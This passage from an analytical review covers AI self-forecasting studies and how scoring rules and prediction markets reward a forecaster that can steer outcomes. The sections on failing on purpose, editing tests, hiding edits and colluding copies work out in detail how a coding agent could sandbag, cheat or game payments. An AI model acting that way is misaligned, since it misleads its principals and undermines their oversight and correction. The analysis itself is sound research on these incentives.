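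The +0.53 figure comes from measuring other models in the same conditions, which a company usually can't do for its own tasks. Blandfort and Pawar use it to separate behavior that models share from behavior particular to one model, not as a standard that self-forecasts have to meet. After accounting for the behavior of other models, they found that forecasts from the exact items still had a small correlation (+0.12) with the model's own behavior, mostly in the tests of discrimination and of giving in to users. Some of that correlation could come from reading the items well rather than from self-knowledge.

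In the study, the larger models did not do detectably better than the smaller ones. Their forecasts from a description had a correlation 0.02 higher, with a margin of error too wide to rule out a modest improvement.

### Noise, and why the agentic results are harder to read

Even a perfect forecaster wouldn't reach a correlation of 1, because the measured rates are uncertain. A model that gives in to users 30% of the time will often show a rate of 20% or 40% over 20 questions. For each model and evaluation, Blandfort and Pawar estimated a noise ceiling, the correlation a perfect forecaster could expect. They left out cases where noise outweighed the real differences between conditions. Self-forecasts based on the exact items typically reached 27% of the ceiling, while forecasts based on the average behavior of other models reached 69%, so noise can't explain why the self-forecasts were weak.

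The ceiling also gives a rough idea of how much there was for a model to know about itself. If r is the correlation between one model's rates and the average of the others, and c is the noise ceiling, then the share of reliable variation that is particular to that model is

1 − (r/c)²

For exam accuracy, the share is about 4%, because models tend to do worse on the same subjects. A model could predict its own accuracy perfectly and still add almost nothing to a generic forecast. For the airline policy, the share is about 97%, so a model's failure to predict its own behavior should be much more informative.

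The airline test and the other agentic tests, in which a model acts over many steps, have their own limitations. The model sees only the opening of an interaction that can run to 40 steps, so a poor forecast may simply reflect how hard long interactions are to predict. The airline correlations rest on just seven conditions. In some agentic tests, several of the larger models never misbehaved, so there was no variation to predict. Those models may be safe, or they may have recognized that they were being tested. The evidence against self-specific knowledge is therefore clearest for single replies, but the company mostly wants to know about long tasks.

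The models' forecasts in the agentic blackmail scenarios are hard to excuse in this way, because the models saw the complete instructions and emails. They still gave forecasts close to zero in almost every case, and the models that did misbehave gave forecasts that were 33 points too low on average.

### Flattering forecasts

On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behavior, models estimated their own rate to be about 15 points lower than the rate for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they were shown the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they estimated their own rate to be higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the tests they specified in advance.

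A flattering forecast is sometimes the more accurate one. When models had only a description of the exam that rewards wrong answers, their forecasts for themselves were 2 points too low, while their forecasts for agents in general were 31 points too high. Asking models about a typical agent instead of themselves removes much of the bias on average, but a company can't rely on it to correct any particular forecast.

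In a follow-up, when the six smaller models predicted their own behavior from a description, 72% of their answers were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the same question was about agents in general. The bias may arise because the models tended to state a policy when asked "would you", such as that they would not do this, but to estimate a frequency when asked about a typical agent. An answer of zero may therefore express a decision, which doesn't bind the instance that does the work.

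Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, found a particularly wide gap for the sort of cheating the company worries about. Across 700 written dilemmas, seven models chose a shortcut only once. In a second study, five models worked on coding tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification, so they could pass the tests only by cheating. Two Claude models never cheated, but two others cheated in 69% and 100% of attempts. Adding one sentence, which said that the specification takes priority, ended the cheating. An agent that hasn't seen its exact instructions can therefore be badly wrong about what it will do, even when it answers candidly.

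Consistent answers are not necessarily accurate either. Blandfort and Pawar got much the same forecasts when they repeated their questions. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire that models answer very consistently, but their answers on a trait close to helpfulness correlated only 0.18 with human ratings of the models' behavior.

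A forecast's accuracy can also depend on whether the behavior occurs in the same conversation. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that models' descriptions of their own sycophancy, or tendency to agree with users too readily, matched their behavior within one conversation but not across separate ones. Their descriptions of their own honesty matched their behavior even across separate conversations. An operator who hides the forecast from the acting instance, so that it can't steer its behavior to fit, may therefore lose some accuracy.

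### Where models do better

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report the best recent evidence that models have information particular to themselves without special training. They gave models four tasks and didn't let them reason in writing before answering. In one, a model predicts the word at a given position in its own reply, up to the tenth. In another, it predicts which of two actions it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. The other two tasks require working backward from an output. In one, the model identifies which of five phrasings of a question produced a particular answer, and in the other, it guesses a secret word from clues that another instance of itself wrote.

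Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Scores for predicting a word ranged from 38% to 60%. Predicting choices in the dilemmas is closer to the kind of forecast a principal would want. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer than its immediate answers to the choices it made after reasoning, so it was doing more than reporting its first reaction.

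The choice of questions probably explains part of the contrast with *Strangers to Themselves*. Naphade and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which three models disagreed, and looked for tasks on which models give different answers. General knowledge of AI assistants is of little use in predicting those answers. In many of Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations, that knowledge is enough to predict most of the behavior, so self-knowledge has less room to improve predictions. But the objection about resemblance also applies to the newer result, which again compares a model with less similar peers. The tasks also involve only single replies.

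Refusals look even more predictable. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models whether they would refuse 300 requests on sensitive topics, along with paraphrases, then gave them each request in a fresh conversation. The requests ranged from safe educational questions to clearly harmful ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its own response correctly 95.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93.0%, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%.

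Accuracy fell sharply, to between 56% and 79%, on requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, which is where a forecast would be most useful. Stated confidence helped identify correct predictions for only some models. Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence rating to 85% of its predictions and was right on 98.3% of those, while Llama was right on 76.3% of the predictions it was most confident about.

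Gondil didn't test whether another model could have made the same predictions, but a simple calculation suggests that one might have. By Gondil's figures, models refused 0.3% of the requests labelled borderline and 57% of those labelled likely harmful. If they also answered all the safer requests and refused all the clearly harmful ones, then a rule that predicts refusal for every likely or clearly harmful request would be right about 93% of the time, without any knowledge of the model. Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than this rule, and two of the other models did worse.

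The result also depends heavily on what counts as a refusal. Claude and GPT models often decline part of a request and help with the rest. When Gondil counted only complete refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped to 56.8%. A principal who pays for such forecasts would have to give the forecaster a precise definition of the event.

### What accuracy would a stake pay for?

A principal could now reasonably use a model's forecasts of whether it will refuse a clear request, and perhaps of which option it will choose in a short reply. Its forecasts of how often it will misbehave across many situations are weak, and there is little evidence that self-forecasts work for long agentic tasks. Models also tend to overestimate their success at tasks. Training a model on its own record can improve some self-forecasts, but it also changes the behavior being forecast.

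Suppose the company pays for forecasts of misbehavior under the quadratic rule, at a dollar per point of score. A forecast that misses the true rate by 23 percentage points, the average for models that saw the exact items, costs the forecaster 2 × 0.23², or about 11 cents a task. A miss of 18 percentage points, the average for a forecast based on other models' behavior, costs about 6 cents. Actual losses would be larger, because misses vary in size and the rule penalizes big ones heavily. A company with data on other models would be paying its agent for a worse forecast than it could make from that data.

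The company could pay only for the agent's improvement over a forecast based on other models' behavior, by subtracting what that forecast would have earned. Honest reporting would still be the agent's best choice if the agent couldn't affect the outcome, because its report doesn't change the amount subtracted. With the average misses above, though, the agent would owe the company about 4 cents a task. This seems to me the fairer way to pay for a model's knowledge of itself, and few current models could earn anything from such forecasts under it.

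Rare misconduct is a separate difficulty because forecasting it accurately earns barely more than denying it. An agent that will edit the test files in 5 of 1,000 tasks earns $990.05 in total if it knows this and forecasts 0.5% for each task, and $990.00 if it knows nothing about itself and always forecasts 0%.

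## What does a payment for accuracy reward when the forecaster controls the outcome?

An agent that edits the test files in 5 of 1,000 tasks, and always forecasts a 0% chance of doing so, earns $990 under the quadratic rule. It would earn only 5 cents more by forecasting its true rate of 0.5%, but $10 more if it stopped editing the files and kept forecasting 0%. The rule therefore pays this agent about 200 times as much for changing its behavior as for correcting its forecast.

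The proof that honest reports pay best assumes that the forecaster can't affect the event, so it doesn't cover a forecaster that controls the outcome. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, and most work on scoring rules still relies on it. A forecaster that can affect the event can earn more by making the outcome easier to predict.

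### Why certainty pays

Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster that reports p when the true probability is q expects to score q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)². An agent that controls the event chooses q as well as p. Whatever q it chooses, it can report the same number, so the penalty in the last term disappears and it expects

G(q) = q² + (1 − q)²

The agent's expected score is 0.50 when q is 50%, 0.58 at 70%, 0.82 at 90%, and 1 at 0% or 100%. The agent therefore scores highest, and equally well, when the event is certain to happen or certain not to.

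Other proper scoring rules have a similar curve. For any fixed report, the expected payment is a weighted average of two amounts, one for each outcome, so it plots as a straight line against q. An honest forecaster's expected payment, G, is the height of the highest line at the true q. The upper edge of a set of straight lines can only bend upward, so G is convex and therefore highest at one end of the range of q. Gneiting and Raftery showed that a rule is strictly proper exactly when it comes from a strictly convex G. A flat G would give the agent no reason to change the outcome, but every report would have the same expected payment, honest or not.

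An agent usually gives something up when it changes its behavior. It therefore moves toward either always or never taking the forecast action, whichever requires giving up less, provided the extra score makes up for the loss.

### When failing on purpose pays

An agent that repairs software can usually guarantee failure more easily than success. With no bonus for passing, the coding agent expects to earn $58 for 100 tasks if it tries and forecasts a 70% chance of passing each one, but it collects $100 if it forecasts 0% and fails them all.

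Suppose that each pass is otherwise worth v to the agent, perhaps as a bonus or as reward in training, and that the company multiplies the score by k. Trying and forecasting honestly is worth 0.7v + 0.58k per task, while forecasting failure and then failing is worth k. Failing is worth more when 0.42k exceeds 0.7v, or when k exceeds about 1.67v. Above that threshold, the payment itself leads the agent to sandbag, even if the agent has no hidden goal and only wants to be paid.

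If the agent passes a share q of equally hard tasks, it earns vq + kG(q) per task. This total is also convex in q, so the agent does best either by trying every time or by failing every time, and partial sandbagging is never the best plan.

By the same calculation, an agent that can pass a share a of its tasks earns more by trying when the bonus v is greater than 2(1 − a)k. With k at one dollar, the break-even bonuses are as follows.

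| Pass rate if the agent tries | Break-even bonus per pass |
|---|---|
| 22% | $1.56 |
| 50% | $1.00 |
| 70% | $0.60 |
| 90% | $0.20 |
| 99% | $0.02 |

Weak agents need the largest bonus to keep trying, because they gain the most score for each pass they give up. The same is true of any agent on hard tasks. If the agent forecasts each task separately and the bonus is 60 cents, it gains by deliberately failing every task it has less than a 70% chance of passing. A company that set its bonus by the agent's average ability would lose roughly the harder half of its repairs. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* describes this selective failure in models that learn to answer questions and state their confidence.

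The break-even bonus never exceeds $2 per dollar of k, so a company that pays at least that much for each pass gives even the weakest agent no reason to fail. *On the effectiveness of reward functions* proves an equivalent limit, and the reward that Damani and colleagues used is exactly at that limit. If they had given the squared error of the stated confidence any more weight relative to the point for a correct answer, a model would have gained by deliberately failing its hardest questions.

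The logarithmic rule, another common proper scoring rule, pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Under this rule, no bonus for passing is large enough to make trying worthwhile in every case. Damani and colleagues point out that the score has no lower bound and can therefore reward wrong answers. Suppose the bonus is $5 and the agent has a 1% chance of passing if it tries. Trying earns an average of 5 cents from the bonus but lowers the expected score payment by 5.6 cents, so the agent earns more on average by failing on purpose.

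The payment for accuracy can also discourage an agent from improving, even if it never fails on purpose. An agent that raises its pass rate from 30% to 40% becomes harder to predict, so its expected payment falls by 6 cents a task. Going from 70% to 80% raises the expected payment by 10 cents a task.

### When steering improves behavior

The same incentive can work in the company's favor if the forecast is about misconduct. An agent that edits the test files in 5% of tasks, and forecasts 5%, earns $0.905 per task on average. If it never edits them and forecasts 0%, it earns $1. Over 100 tasks, it would gain $9.50 by giving up five edits, so it should stop unless each edit is worth more than $1.90 to it.

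The agent would also score 1 by always editing the files, but it would have to add 95 edits instead of dropping five. If each change in behavior takes about the same effort, the payment pushes the rate of misconduct toward zero when it starts below one half and toward 100% when it starts above. Most misconduct is rare, so the payment will usually reduce it. But Ozer and Nti found a model that cheated on 69% of its attempts at coding tasks with contradictory tests, and such a model may need fewer changes to always cheat than to never cheat. The payment also depends on which edits the company detects, so an agent that can hide its edits has another way to make a forecast of 0% look accurate.

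Some principals want predictability for its own sake. *Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) considers a company that hires people to photograph a particular place and needs to know when each will work. It also mentions electricity suppliers and shuttle bus operators, which have to keep expensive reserves if they can't predict demand. For these principals, a forecast that leads people to act as they said they would is a success.

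Oka and colleagues prove that a worker who plans optimally and is paid by a strictly proper rule will forecast accurately and have no reason to depart from the plan later. Without such a rule, this can fail. But the worker may have to do something wasteful to be predictable. In their example, the next day has a 70% chance of being sunny, 20% of being cloudy and 10% of being rainy. Working in the daytime is worth 10 to the worker if it is sunny, 5 if cloudy and 0 if rainy, while working at night is worth 0, 5 and 8 respectively.

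If the maximum reward is 5, the worker forecasts a 90% chance of working in the daytime and switches to the night only if it rains. If the maximum reward is 10, the best plan is to forecast 100% and work in the daytime whatever the weather. On a rainy day, the worker then gives up 8 in value to keep the forecast accurate. Oka and colleagues show that this loss cannot exceed the maximum reward, so a principal can limit it by keeping the reward small. But a small reward also gives the worker less reason to work out an accurate forecast.

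### When the forecast itself moves the outcome

The photographer and the sandbagging agent both end up with accurate forecasts because each can choose a behavior and then report it. Some forecasters influence the outcome only through the forecast itself, when other people read it and react. The true probability then depends on the report, so the forecaster can't choose the two separately. Researchers call this performative prediction.

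Oesterheld and colleagues represent the forecast's influence on the event by a function f, where f(p) is the true probability of the event once the forecaster has reported p. A fixed point is a forecast that is still right after people have reacted to it, so that f(p) = p. If f is continuous, at least one fixed point exists. They treat reporting a fixed point as the standard of honesty.

In their main example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is

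f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the quadratic rule, the AI can expect these scores.

| Forecast of a run | Chance of a run after the forecast | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

The AI earns the most by announcing that a run is certain. This forecast is not quite accurate, but it makes a run more than nine times as likely as a forecast of 10% would. Requiring the AI to report a fixed point wouldn't solve the problem either, because 10% and 90% are both fixed points and get the same score, even though a run is far less likely after a forecast of 10%.

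The gap between honesty and profit also appears in other cases. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for any strictly proper rule and any fixed point strictly between 0% and 100%, there are cases in which it is the only fixed point and another report still pays more. They also show that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, there is zero probability that any report strictly between 0% and 100% is both a fixed point and the report with the highest expected score.

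Under the quadratic rule, the penalty for exaggerating grows with the square of the error, while the gain from pushing the outcome toward certainty grows only in proportion to the exaggeration. Making the exaggeration one tenth as large cuts the penalty to one hundredth but the gain only to one tenth. A small enough exaggeration in the right direction therefore raises the expected payment. The exceptions are fixed points where a small change in the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, or where G is at its lowest and a small shift in the outcome gains nothing.

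### How large the errors are

For two outcomes under the quadratic rule, the error has a simple form. Let s be the forecast's influence, the number of points by which the true probability moves when the forecast moves by one point. If the best-paying report lies strictly between 0% and 100%, it satisfies

p − f(p) = s(p − ½)

The error is zero if the forecast has no influence, and it grows as the forecast moves away from 50%. Suppose the company gives the coding agent more computing time when its forecast is high, so that each extra 10 points in the forecast adds 2 points to the pass rate. The influence is 0.2, and the fixed point is 70%. The agent earns the most by forecasting 77%, and it then passes 71% of the tasks. It gains only about half a cent per task over the honest forecast of 70%, so a modest reason to be honest could outweigh the incentive.

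A forecast can also make itself less likely to come true. Suppose the company supervises the agent more closely when it forecasts a high rate of test editing, and each extra 10 points in the forecast lowers the true rate by 2 points. If a 5% forecast would match the true rate, the best-paying forecast is about 11%, which lowers the true rate to about 4%. An agent with no objection to supervision would exaggerate its own misconduct, because the extra supervision makes its behavior easier to predict.

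Oesterheld and colleagues give a more general limit on the error of the best-paying report:

error ≤ influence × steepness of G ÷ curvature of G

The steepness of G measures how much the forecaster gains by shifting the outcome, and its curvature measures how much the forecaster loses by misreporting. For two outcomes, the quadratic rule therefore keeps the error below half the influence, or 10 percentage points when the influence is 0.2. The logarithmic rule is worse at preventing deliberate failure, but it limits exaggeration more tightly. Its limit converts to about 4.5 percentage points at the same influence.

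In simulations with two outcomes and a linear f, the worst errors under the quadratic rule matched the theoretical limit until the influence reached one half, when the error was 25 percentage points. Beyond that, the best-paying report is always 0% or 100%. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, measuring error as the straight-line distance between the reported and true lists of probabilities. The average error was 0.10, and a quarter of the cases had errors above 0.138. They conclude that errors above 5–10% are common in this setting. In these toy models, the forecaster knows exactly how the world will respond, but a real forecaster would often have to guess.

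The size of the error also depends on details the principal may not know. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) studies an expert who can shift the true probability but expects a penalty for lying. It finds that the best forecast varies widely with the scoring rule, the way the forecast influences the event and the initial probability. It adds that if every possible forecast would change the probability, then in a strict sense the expert cannot avoid manipulating the world.

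### What a different scoring rule can repair

Since the error depends on the shape of G, a principal can try to reduce it by choosing a better shape. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, in theory, this works for an event with two outcomes. A principal who knows an upper limit on the forecast's influence can construct a proper rule whose best-paying report is as close to accurate as the principal likes. The rule uses an exponential function, which keeps the steepness of G small relative to its curvature everywhere.

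The drawback is that the stakes become very uneven. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds but only a few cents near one half. An AI system trained this way might learn to forecast well only where the stakes are high. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with the same guarantee has this unevenness, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the principal demands more accuracy.

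The forecaster would still prefer some fixed points to others. Under the exponential rule, G rises across the whole range, so the newspaper's AI would favor the highest fixed point, or the lowest if the principal reversed the rule. A principal who knows that a bank run is bad can choose the version that favors 10%. But this only works if the principal knows in advance which outcome is better, and it gives the AI a reason to work toward that outcome as well as forecast it.

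With three or more outcomes, even the theoretical repair fails, because under any rule some misreports lose the forecaster little compared with what it can gain by shifting the probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when the forecaster's influence is small, the smallest error a principal can guarantee is at least proportional to that influence. The company would face this problem if it asked for separate probabilities that a task would end in an honest pass, a failure or an edit to the tests. Other payment schemes drop some of the assumptions behind this result, for example by using more than one forecaster.

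### Does the forecaster maximize its score?

All these results concern a forecaster that looks for the report with the highest expected score, taking into account how the report itself affects the outcome. An AI system might not do this, even if its developer trained it with a proper scoring rule.

A model that learns from a fixed set of past events can't change them with its forecasts, so training doesn't reward it for influencing outcomes. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* argues that such a model may never learn to influence them. If it later makes a forecast that does affect the event, and it can predict that effect, it may simply look for a fixed point, which is a forecast that matches what the model expects to happen once the forecast is made. Binder and colleagues trained models under similar conditions, using records of the models' own past answers, which new forecasts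 couldn't change.

A model can also learn from live outcomes without learning to steer them. Suppose the newspaper's developer compares each forecast with what happened and adjusts the model toward the result, ignoring that a different forecast might have changed it. If the model starts by forecasting a 50% chance of a run, the true chance is 47.6%, so the adjustments lower the forecast on average until it reaches 10%. If it starts at 65%, the true chance is 66%, and the forecast climbs to 90%. The starting forecast determines whether the bank is likely to survive, but the training doesn't push the model toward the profitable forecast of 100%.

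Reinforcement learning can produce a different result. If the developer has the model try many forecasts and reinforces the ones that score well, the scores include the forecasts' effect on readers, and a forecast of 100% scores best. Oesterheld and colleagues confirm that methods of this kind favor the report that scores highest over the fixed point. The same applies to a coding agent that learns by forecasting its results, doing the work and receiving a reward for accuracy, and its behavior changes along with its forecasts.

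A forecaster's decision theory might also matter. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a forecaster that reasons causally, and believes its report does not cause the outcome, can settle only on a fixed point. One that reasons evidentially would choose the report with the highest expected score. This could matter even if the company hides the forecast from the instance that does the work. The forecasting instance then can't influence the work through its report, but if both instances run on the same model, it could still treat its forecast as evidence of what the other will do.

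An older post, *predictors as agents*, disputed that an ordinary predictor would be harmless. It argued that when several fixed points exist, a predictor will choose the one on which it scores best, although its author later doubted part of the argument. The examples above suggest that whether this happens depends on the training method. Trying out forecasts and keeping the best compares fixed points with each other, but adjusting forecasts toward observed results does not.

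One stage of training can restore an incentive that another leaves out. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive hidden when a system behaves as if it were absent, and warns that changing the training method can reveal it. For example, a developer might run many versions of a training process and keep the one whose models score best over time. Even if each version only adjusts forecasts toward results, this selection favors any version whose models learn to make the results more predictable.

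A company that chooses among coding agents by their forecasting records makes the same kind of selection. An agent that forecasts failure on the hardest tasks and then fails them on purpose will have a better forecasting record than an equally skilled agent that tries to complete them. The company won't be able to detect this from the records because, as King and Mertens observe, self-fulfilling prophecies "prompt no error signals".

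## What happens to a market when traders can influence the outcome?

A company could open a prediction market on a coding agent's behavior instead of paying the agent for an accurate self-forecast. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the agent edits a test file in the coming month. Engineers, outside traders and the agent can trade it, and the company reads a price of 5 cents as a 5% chance. A lone forecaster who controls an event earns the most by making the outcome certain. In a market, traders' profits also depend on what other people believe, and two traders may want opposite outcomes.

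### Moving the price and moving the event

Price manipulation means trading to change a price that somebody will act on. If the company checks the agent's code by hand whenever the price rises above 10 cents, the agent could avoid the checks by selling contracts until the price falls, without changing its behavior. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, studies traders who, like this agent, have a stake in the decision that the market informs.

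Outcome manipulation means changing the event being forecast. If a contract pays out when an agent edits a test file, a trader who has bought it could provoke the agent into editing one, or the agent could simply edit one itself.

Other traders can correct a manipulated price because they can profit by buying contracts that sell for less than they are worth. Earlier research, reviewed in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026), largely concluded that manipulation need not make prices less accurate. In laboratory markets, other traders expected biased orders and discounted them, and attempts to move prices in real markets had only brief effects. However, *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) warns that traders with enough money may keep prices wrong for meaningful periods. In the experiment described in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*,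 managers who merely suspected manipulation made worse decisions because they stopped trusting the price.

When a trader manipulates the outcome, other traders have no wrong price to correct. If an agent is going to edit a file, a contract that pays $1 if it does should trade near $1, and anyone who bets against it loses.

### Traders who work for or against a project

*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models a company whose employees bet on whether a project will meet its deadline. The employees start with different opinions, and each has some private information. Each can also put effort into making success more or less likely.

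The model works with odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On a logarithmic scale, the influences on a trader's belief simply add up:

log-odds of success = the trader's initial log-odds + everyone's private evidence + everyone's effort

Effort counts as positive if it helps the project and negative if it hurts. It costs the same in either direction, and each further unit costs more than the last. A given effort changes the log-odds by a fixed amount, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting point. Effort that doubles the odds raises a 50% chance to 67%, but a 5% chance only to about 10% and a 95% chance only to 97%.

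An employee who holds more contracts on a project's success than on its failure has a long position, and will be richer if the project succeeds. Even a small long position is a reason to help the project, because the first bit of effort is almost no burden. An employee with a short position, who holds more contracts on failure, has the same kind of reason to hinder it. Only an employee who holds equal numbers of both has no reason to do either.

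When optimistic employees bet that a project will succeed, pessimistic employees take the other side, so the market gives some of them a reason to help the project and others a reason to hinder it. One employee stays late to finish the work while another delays an approval. Much of this effort is wasted because it cancels out.

Opposing traders' efforts to influence the outcome usually don't cancel completely. Suppose two traders are equally averse to risk and the price is 20 cents. The optimist believes the probability is 33% and the pessimist believes it is 11%, so the gaps between their probabilities and the price are about 13 and 9 points. In the model, the cost each trader will accept for a little more effort is proportional to that gap. If this cost rises in proportion to the effort already made, the optimist contributes about three units of effort for every two that the pessimist contributes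 against. Four of those five units cancel, and only one affects the outcome.

Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that the two traders' opposing efforts to influence the outcome cancel only when the price is 50 cents. At any other price, their net effect is to move the event's probability toward 50%, but never past it. The trader whose belief is closer to 50% can change the probability more with the same effort, and so has more reason to try.

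The price can still be a correct probability. Traders infer the total of evidence and effort from the price, and in equilibrium the price equals the probability that someone with the market's average starting opinion would assign given that total. If the project had a 20% chance before the market opened and the traders' efforts raise it to 25%, the price is 25 cents. An executive who reads that price gets a correct forecast but can't tell from it that the chances used to be lower.

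This result depends on the assumption that a trader's willingness to gamble a given sum doesn't change with wealth. Without it, Ottaviani and Sørensen expect manipulation to bias the price. They also assume that traders take the price as given, even though the traders' own efforts affect it. They admit this may be unrealistic, and it would be especially unrealistic for a trader with complete control of the event.

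### Two players who trade and then vote

*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) studies traders with much more control. Alice and Bob each receive a private signal, 0 or 1, about something they will later vote on. The market opens at 50 cents. Alice moves the price first, and then Bob may get a chance to move it. Afterwards each votes 0 or 1, and the contract pays the average of the two votes in dollars, which is nothing, 50 cents or $1. If Bob hasn't traded, he votes according to his signal. Anyone who has traded votes for whatever pays them most.

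A scoring rule sets each trader's payment, which is the score of the price they leave minus the score of the price they found. Whoever runs the market covers the cost. Under the quadratic rule, a trader's profit is the squared error of the old price minus that of the new one.

If Alice raises the price above 50 cents, she gains from a high outcome and will vote 1, whatever her signal was. Bob can work this out, so he knows the contract will pay $1 if he votes 1 and 50 cents if he votes 0. Whichever way he votes, he can set the price exactly equal to the payout, which earns him the squared distance between Alice's price and the payout. He therefore picks the payout that is further from her price.

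| Alice's price | Bob's profit if he votes with her | Bob's profit if he votes against her |
|---|---|---|
| $0.60 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| $0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| $0.90 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Bob switches sides when Alice raises the price to 0.75 or lowers it to 0.25. Under the logarithmic rule, the thresholds are 0.8 and 0.2.

When Bob is likely to trade, Alice moves the price exactly to a threshold, Bob moves it the rest of the way to $1 or $0, and they vote the same way. Chakraborty and Das call this equilibrium collusive, although Alice and Bob don't need to communicate. Alice's price shows only which signal she thinks Bob is more likely to have, and Bob's vote doesn't depend on his signal. *Trading On A Rigged Game*, the longer account of the model, puts Alice's share of the joint profit at 75% under the quadratic rule and about 68% under the logarithmic rule.

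When Bob is very unlikely to trade, Alice is mostly dealing with an honest voter. She does best by forecasting his vote and setting the price to the outcome she expects, so the price is informative. In one example with the quadratic rule, Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's signal is 1, and her price is informative only if the probability that Bob trades is below 4.63%. If he trades 4% of the time, she sets the price at 86 cents. Bob would then vote against her if he did trade, and she accepts that risk only because it is small.

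The limit varies with the rule and with Alice's beliefs. In an example with the logarithmic rule, prices are informative if Bob trades less than about 17% of the time. Two players who decide the outcome between them are close to the worst case, and Chakraborty and Das expect only weak incentives to manipulate when each person has a small effect on the outcome.

### A market on an AI system's conduct

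Neither model was written for AI systems, and the applications that follow are inferences from them.

If the coding agent is the only trader with any influence, and the contract on test editing costs 5 cents, the agent could buy 1,000 contracts with $50, edit one test file and make a profit of $950. If it instead spent the $50 betting against test editing, at 95 cents a contract, and then left the tests alone, it would make about $2.63. A quadratic payment for accuracy usually discourages rare misconduct, but the market pays the agent most for doing what other people think it won't do.

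If other traders knew that the agent was trading, they would refuse to sell it the contract for 5 cents. They might refuse to sell at any price below $1, in which case there would be little trade and little information. An automated market maker like the one Alice and Bob use has to sell anyway, and the company that funds it would bear the loss. If the agent bets on its own good conduct instead, it has a reason to behave well.

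Several copies of the agent might trade and share an interest in the profit. If they take the same side, their efforts to influence the outcome compound. For example, if each of three copies doubles the odds of an edit, a 5% chance becomes about 30%. Alice stops at 75 cents because Bob would otherwise vote against her. If Bob were a copy that shared her profit, he would have no reason to do that, so she could move the price straight to $1. Copies of one model might also arrive at the same plan without communicating.

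The company could try to keep most of the working copies out of the market, since prices in the voting game are informative when Bob rarely trades. But that result depends on Bob voting honestly whenever he hasn't traded, and a copy that holds no contract may still help another copy win if it cares about that copy's winnings.

Outsiders can influence the agent too. Someone who has bought the contract could send the agent tasks that tempt it to edit the tests. Some of Ozer and Nti's models cheated when the tests were contradictory, and one added instruction stopped them. It could therefore take little effort for someone who submits tasks to provoke cheating, or for someone who writes the instructions to prevent it. If the contract were on the agent's pass rate, a rival firm could bet on failure and then sabotage the software that the agent depends on.

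The model of the two employees suggests that when misconduct is rare, traders would work harder to provoke it than to prevent it. Suppose the price is 5 cents, and one trader believes the odds of an edit are twice what the price implies while another believes they are half. The first will work almost twice as hard to cause an edit as the second will to prevent one. The market would then make misconduct more common, unless preventing an edit is much easier than provoking one or the company adds safeguards.

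### Employees who bet on their own projects

The best field evidence on corporate markets comes from *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), which studied markets at Google, Ford and the conglomerate Koch Industries. These markets mostly forecast well. At Ford, the market's weekly sales forecasts had a 25% lower squared error than the company expert's, although with so few weeks of data the difference could be chance.

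Google's markets are the most relevant, because any employee could bet on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals. Prices were too optimistic, especially on whether projects would finish on time, which was the outcome employees could influence most. Contracts on timely completion were overpriced by about 24 cents per dollar of payout, after allowing for other biases. The markets on product quality and demand had no clear optimistic bias, and those on outside news were too pessimistic. Koch's markets covered only outside events, and their prices were close to unbiased.

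Employees don't appear to have successfully manipulated outcomes by betting on deadlines and then working to meet them. If they had, more projects should have finished on time than the early prices implied. Project members and their friends made about 10% of the trades and leaned toward optimism, but they didn't profit from it. Some may have been manipulating prices to impress managers, and others were probably overconfident. The optimism was stronger after Google's share price rose, which suggests it came from mood rather than strategy.

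The stakes were also small. Google's prize budget was $10,000 a quarter, or roughly $25 to $100 for each active trader, and few engineers would delay a product launch for that much. The Google data are therefore weak evidence about how people or AI systems would behave with more to gain.

A market can also change an outcome even when no trader is manipulating it. Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for a new project, and traders were betting heavily on another failure. A manager joked to the whole company about the traders' pessimism, then announced a change of plan, and Google met the goal that quarter. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to test such effects by choosing at random which goals would have a market, but they calculated that Google had too few goals to reveal an effect of any plausible size.

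### Bitcoin bets that traders could tip

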